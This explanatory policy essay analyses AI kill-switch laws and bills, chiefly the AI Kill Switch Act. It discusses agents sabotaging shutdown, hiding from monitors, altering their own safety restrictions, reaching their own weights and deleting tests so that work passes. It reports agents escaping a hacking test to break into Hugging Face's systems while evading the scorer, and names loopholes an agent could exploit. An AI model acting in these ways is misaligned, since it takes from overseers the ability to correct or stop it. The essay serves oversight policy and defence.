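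An undefined or unused switch gives no protection if it isn't connected, if nobody is entitled to use it, or if the people in charge wouldn't use it in any emergency. It gives almost none against harms that happen faster than people can improvise. In June, about nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the loss of public access. That delay may be acceptable for a model that criminals might misuse over the following weeks, but it would be far too long to stop an agent that could copy itself to another company's servers in ten minutes.

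An undefined switch gives some protection against slower and more visible dangers, but nobody can rely on it. As self-modifying systems improve, such a switch is likely to fail to protect people more often, because the time available to improvise a decision may shrink while the decision itself becomes harder.

Developers who can't yet describe the danger can still set much of the shutdown procedure in advance. They can name the person who decides and, as with OpenAI's timed alerts, have the system pause automatically if that person doesn't respond in time. An engineer who sees something strange can then report it without having to prove that it is dangerous.

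## Trigger conditions in laws and bills

A law can require companies to have a working shutdown switch, specify when someone must use it, or both. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a running system. The others mostly require suspending a service or one use of it.

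### Rules that require a switch

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of the models and derivatives under their control. Each developer would have had to describe in its own safety protocol the conditions under which it would shut down. Because the bill left those conditions to the developer, a company could have chosen one that it never expected to meet.

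Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The supplier must build the system so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state. Under an introductory recital, the system should also have built-in limits it can't override, a form of tamper resistance. But the same recital leaves the overseer to decide "if, when and how to intervene", and Perez points out that no public authority can press the button.

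Article 26(5) comes closer to a trigger. An organisation must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if nobody has been hurt yet. For example, if a hospital's triage software begins to rank emergencies too low after an update, the hospital must stop using it as soon as staff have reason to suspect the problem.

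However, the duty doesn't specify a measurement or a limit, and the hospital that judges the risk also needs the software. The hospital has to suspend only its own use, so other customers may keep using the software, and the developer may keep working on the next version. A coding agent that improves itself inside a laboratory usually wouldn't be a high-risk system.

National authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of a high-risk system that breaks the rules, but they may give its operator up to fifteen working days to comply. A system whose capability grew by 5% a day would become about 2.8 times as capable in those three weeks.

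The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. The code's description of loss of control includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. This is the closest the EU rules come to a trigger for self-improvement, but each company decides which risks are acceptable.

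### Triggers in existing laws

The table compares Article 26(5) with triggers that Perez found elsewhere.

| Law | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The user has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or rights | The user suspends its own use |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Developers, providers or users activate an emergency shutdown if a central government agency requires it, unless they have good cause not to |
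| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The developer and provider fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require a suspension or recall |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | A major security threat | The provider limits the service's functions or stops it |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as required | The provider revokes the licence within 96 hours |

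The Korean trigger allows a system to be stopped before anyone is hurt. But it covers only physical harm, so it might not apply to an agent copying itself to another company's servers. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. Vietnam's main trigger requires an incident first, but the authorities can also act on a risk of serious harm from systems that were already running when the law took effect.

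California's labelling rule has the clearest trigger of the five because it depends on a fact that people can check and sets a deadline in hours. However, its purpose is labelling rather than safety, and the system keeps running for every other customer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act describe a condition that would suit a self-modifying system much better. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But this condition triggers only a report, because neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

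### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has not become law. Unlike SB 1047, it lists events that would let the government order a stop.

The bill covers companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others, for instance as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

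A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the list doesn't mention training. "Shut down" might include stopping a training run, but the bill doesn't define the term, and a company could stop a model from answering questions while still training it.

The Secretary could order a stop after any of four "covered incidents":

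1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

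The definition of loss of control includes four examples: a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, altering its operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Most of these events involve interference with the shutdown mechanism or with human control, and only the deaths and economic damage require actual harm. None depends on how capable a system is or how fast it improves. A system could become ten times as capable in a week without causing a covered incident, as long as it hid nothing and did what its developer intended.

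The general definition of loss of control is also very broad. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that detects it, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies must report every covered incident within fifteen days of learning of it, so a literal reading could produce thousands of reports about incidents like this and make the few important ones hard to find.

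#### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means and report the incident to Congress.

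The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Keeping the system off during the dispute is sensible if the danger is real, though a false alarm could leave customers without service for at least several days.

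A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would take in about $110 million a day, so even the larger fine would be less than a fifth of that. The government could also sue, but a lawsuit is slow compared with how quickly the system can act.

A company that corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not have violated the law. If a broken stop command counted as such a defect, a company could run a system with no working switch for almost a month without penalty.

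The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one ability, or move work to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would give officials the intermediate options that Lieu found missing in June. But the bill sets no conditions for restarting a stopped system.

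#### Altering restrictions and reaching the weights

Two of the loss-of-control examples matter most for self-modification. One is altering a safety restriction without authorisation. An agent that is allowed to edit its own tools but needs a person's approval to install the changes would do this if it removed the approval step, and the government could then act before the agent installed anything harmful. The other is the clause on weights, which could apply even earlier because an agent generally needs to reach its weights before it can copy or retrain itself.

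Both clauses have gaps. An agent might leave a restriction untouched but rewrite another part of its program so that the restriction has no effect. Further training could weaken a model's habit of accepting shutdown without changing any written rule. And an agent that trained a successor from scratch wouldn't need its own weights.

It is also unclear whether altering a restriction is enough by itself to count as a covered incident. The bill presents the four examples as cases of pursuing an unintended goal, so a company could argue that an agent that removed the approval step to finish its assigned work was still pursuing the intended goal. Congress could settle this by listing unauthorised changes to a safety restriction as a separate category of covered incident.

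### Hard cases

Suppose a developer tells an agent to improve itself in any way that raises its score, and the agent deletes a safety check that slows it down. The developer authorised changes in general but may never have thought about that check. The bill doesn't require authorisation to be specific, so the developer could say the agent had permission. This clause wouldn't apply if the developer had knowingly approved the deletion, however dangerous the result. A better rule would require a named person to approve each change to a safety restriction.

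The bill may not cover a model used only inside a company. It defines a covered company as one that offers "such technology" to others and earns money from it. If "such technology" means each model separately, an internal model falls outside the bill, even if it is building the next generation. If the phrase means the technology in general, a company that sells one large model is covered, and its duties extend to the models it keeps for itself. The second reading would protect people better, but neither would cover a laboratory that sold nothing.

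**A cheap but capable successor.** Suppose a model takes $200 million of computing power to develop, then trains a better one for $5 million. The bill doesn't make clear whether the parent's cost counts towards the successor's. If it doesn't, the more dangerous system falls outside the law. Falling costs create the same problem more slowly. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, as Epoch's estimates imply, a system that costs $400 million today would cost $100 million in 9 to 29 months. The Secretary could adjust the definition each year and would have to consider capability, but a self-improving system might improve too quickly for annual adjustments to keep up.

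Supporters have differed on whether the emergency power covers a danger that has not yet caused an incident. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the power would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the group's summary, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, describes an order issued after a serious incident "has occurred". The summary is right, because the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the clause on graduated measures.

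This requirement may be met long before any harm occurs, since an attempt to hide from a monitor is itself an incident. But if tests showed that an obedient model could help its users disable a power grid, the Secretary couldn't order a stop until a covered incident occurred. Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Yet the bill would probably not have authorised that withdrawal, because a way for users to get past a model's safeguards is not by itself a covered incident.

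**Misbehaviour during a test.** The bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or "other structured testing". The exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately give models a chance to misbehave, and companies would test less if any misbehaviour they found could lead to a shutdown order. But tests also provide much of the best evidence that a system would tamper with its switch. If a model disabled its monitor in nine out of ten realistic tests, the Secretary would still have to wait for it to do so in ordinary use.

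#### The incident behind the bill

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and its sponsors cite the attack as a reason for the law.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify as a loss of control, since OpenAI didn't intend it. The agents also tried to evade the automated scorer, which might count as concealment from a monitoring mechanism. However, all of this began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so the attack doesn't fit that definition. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still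 working on the test.

The exclusion is better read as covering only what happens inside a test's controlled environment. Otherwise a company could escape the law by calling an uncontrolled experiment a test. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that the exclusion no longer applies once a system affects computers or people outside the test.

Even if the incident did qualify, an order would have come too late to stop the attack. Until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the Secretary wouldn't have known which company to order or what to require, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped it. An order could still have kept the agents offline while investigators worked out how they had escaped.

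### California's order and recommendations

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked state agencies to work out how an emergency shutoff could operate. Executive Order N-9-26 gave them until 16 November 2026, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). Newsom's office named expert advisers for the order in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) and published the results on 18 November.

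*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, summarises recommendations that would require companies to develop and verify procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report in the Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

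Making refusal part of the trigger gives the people who know the system best the first chance to stop it. It also slows the response, and a company can stall without refusing, for instance by asking for more evidence. A statute could limit the delay by treating silence as refusal after a fixed period, perhaps an hour for an agent that is spreading and a day for a weakness that nobody is exploiting yet.

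California also goes further than the federal bill by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI designing its own successor "without human input". A cap with that definition would not apply to any company where an employee approved each design. The Lost Coast Outpost describes a broader power to limit the use of AI to design AI, which would cover work that companies already do. Legislators would have to decide which uses to limit and by how much.

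Another recommendation would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A law could use this figure as a trigger. For example, if the share of a company's research computing used this way rose from 10% to 60% in three months, the law could require an outside evaluation before the next training run. An auditor could check this share more easily than the amount of human input, although it wouldn't show whether the work was dangerous.

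The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. None of them is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm" and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plan to expand an AI's capabilities, according to a summary by the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Unlike the federal bill, the initiative would allow the state to act before an incident. But the delay would depend on the company giving notice of the expansion, which it could do only if it had planned or noticed the expansion.

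Feldgoise and colleagues include two bills in Congress, one from Representative Kean and the Senate's S. 5417, among the recent proposals for AI kill switches. By October 2026, Perez notes, Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI, so the government still had to rely on other laws, as it had in June.

### Critics and supporters

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026, in Lawfare) objects that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly names who decides. It is less clear about what would be shut off, because it doesn't mention training, and about when, because its definition of loss of control could cover anything from a deleted test to an attack on a power station.

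Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen reject the idea more broadly in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They argue that science fiction inspired the bill and that good science fiction makes bad policy. In their example, an AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. This is a fair warning about relying on an order to the developer, since a company that has lost control of its servers can't obey one. But it is also a reason to require a switch that the AI can't reach, and to test it in advance. The July incident makes an escaped AI harder to dismiss as fiction, though that attack was far less serious than the one they imagine.

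Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision. They find that if an AI escaped its company's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't solve this problem, because its orders go to the covered company, and the power supplier or a cloud company that only rented out the computers might not be covered.

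Supporters make a more modest case than the bill's title suggests. In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut their systems down when something goes wrong. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to a car's brakes and expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill but says the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI needs further work.

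Steinhauser's point seems right even if the triggers need redrafting. A requirement to build and maintain a switch would help a company that wanted to stop, regardless of what the government could order. Beall's comparison to brakes is less reassuring for self-modifying systems, because a driver who trusts the brakes may go faster, and these switches have not been tested against a system that is trying to disable them.

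### When to press an international off switch

An order to an American company can't stop a developer in another country, which is one reason Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a worldwide off switch. The institute also asks when governments should use one. This is harder to decide than when to shut down one company's model, because using the switch by mistake would stop projects everywhere, including those of countries that saw no danger.

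Governments would also disagree for selfish reasons. A country behind in AI might welcome a halt, but the leading country would have the most to lose. Suppose five governments must decide whether a real danger justifies pressing the switch, and each has an independent 80% chance of saying yes. If all five must agree, the chance that they press it is only 33%. If three are enough, the chance rises to 94%, but an outvoted country may refuse to comply. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since allies tend to vote together.

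Governments would have less to argue about if they agreed on a trigger beforehand. They could choose an event that inspectors from several countries could verify, such as an AI running copies of itself on computers its developer doesn't control. That would be easier to establish than a general claim that AI has become too dangerous. But this trigger might come too late, because the inspectors would then have to find the copies. An earlier trigger, such as an AI copying itself in a test, would give governments more time, but they would have to halt valuable work before anything had gone wrong.
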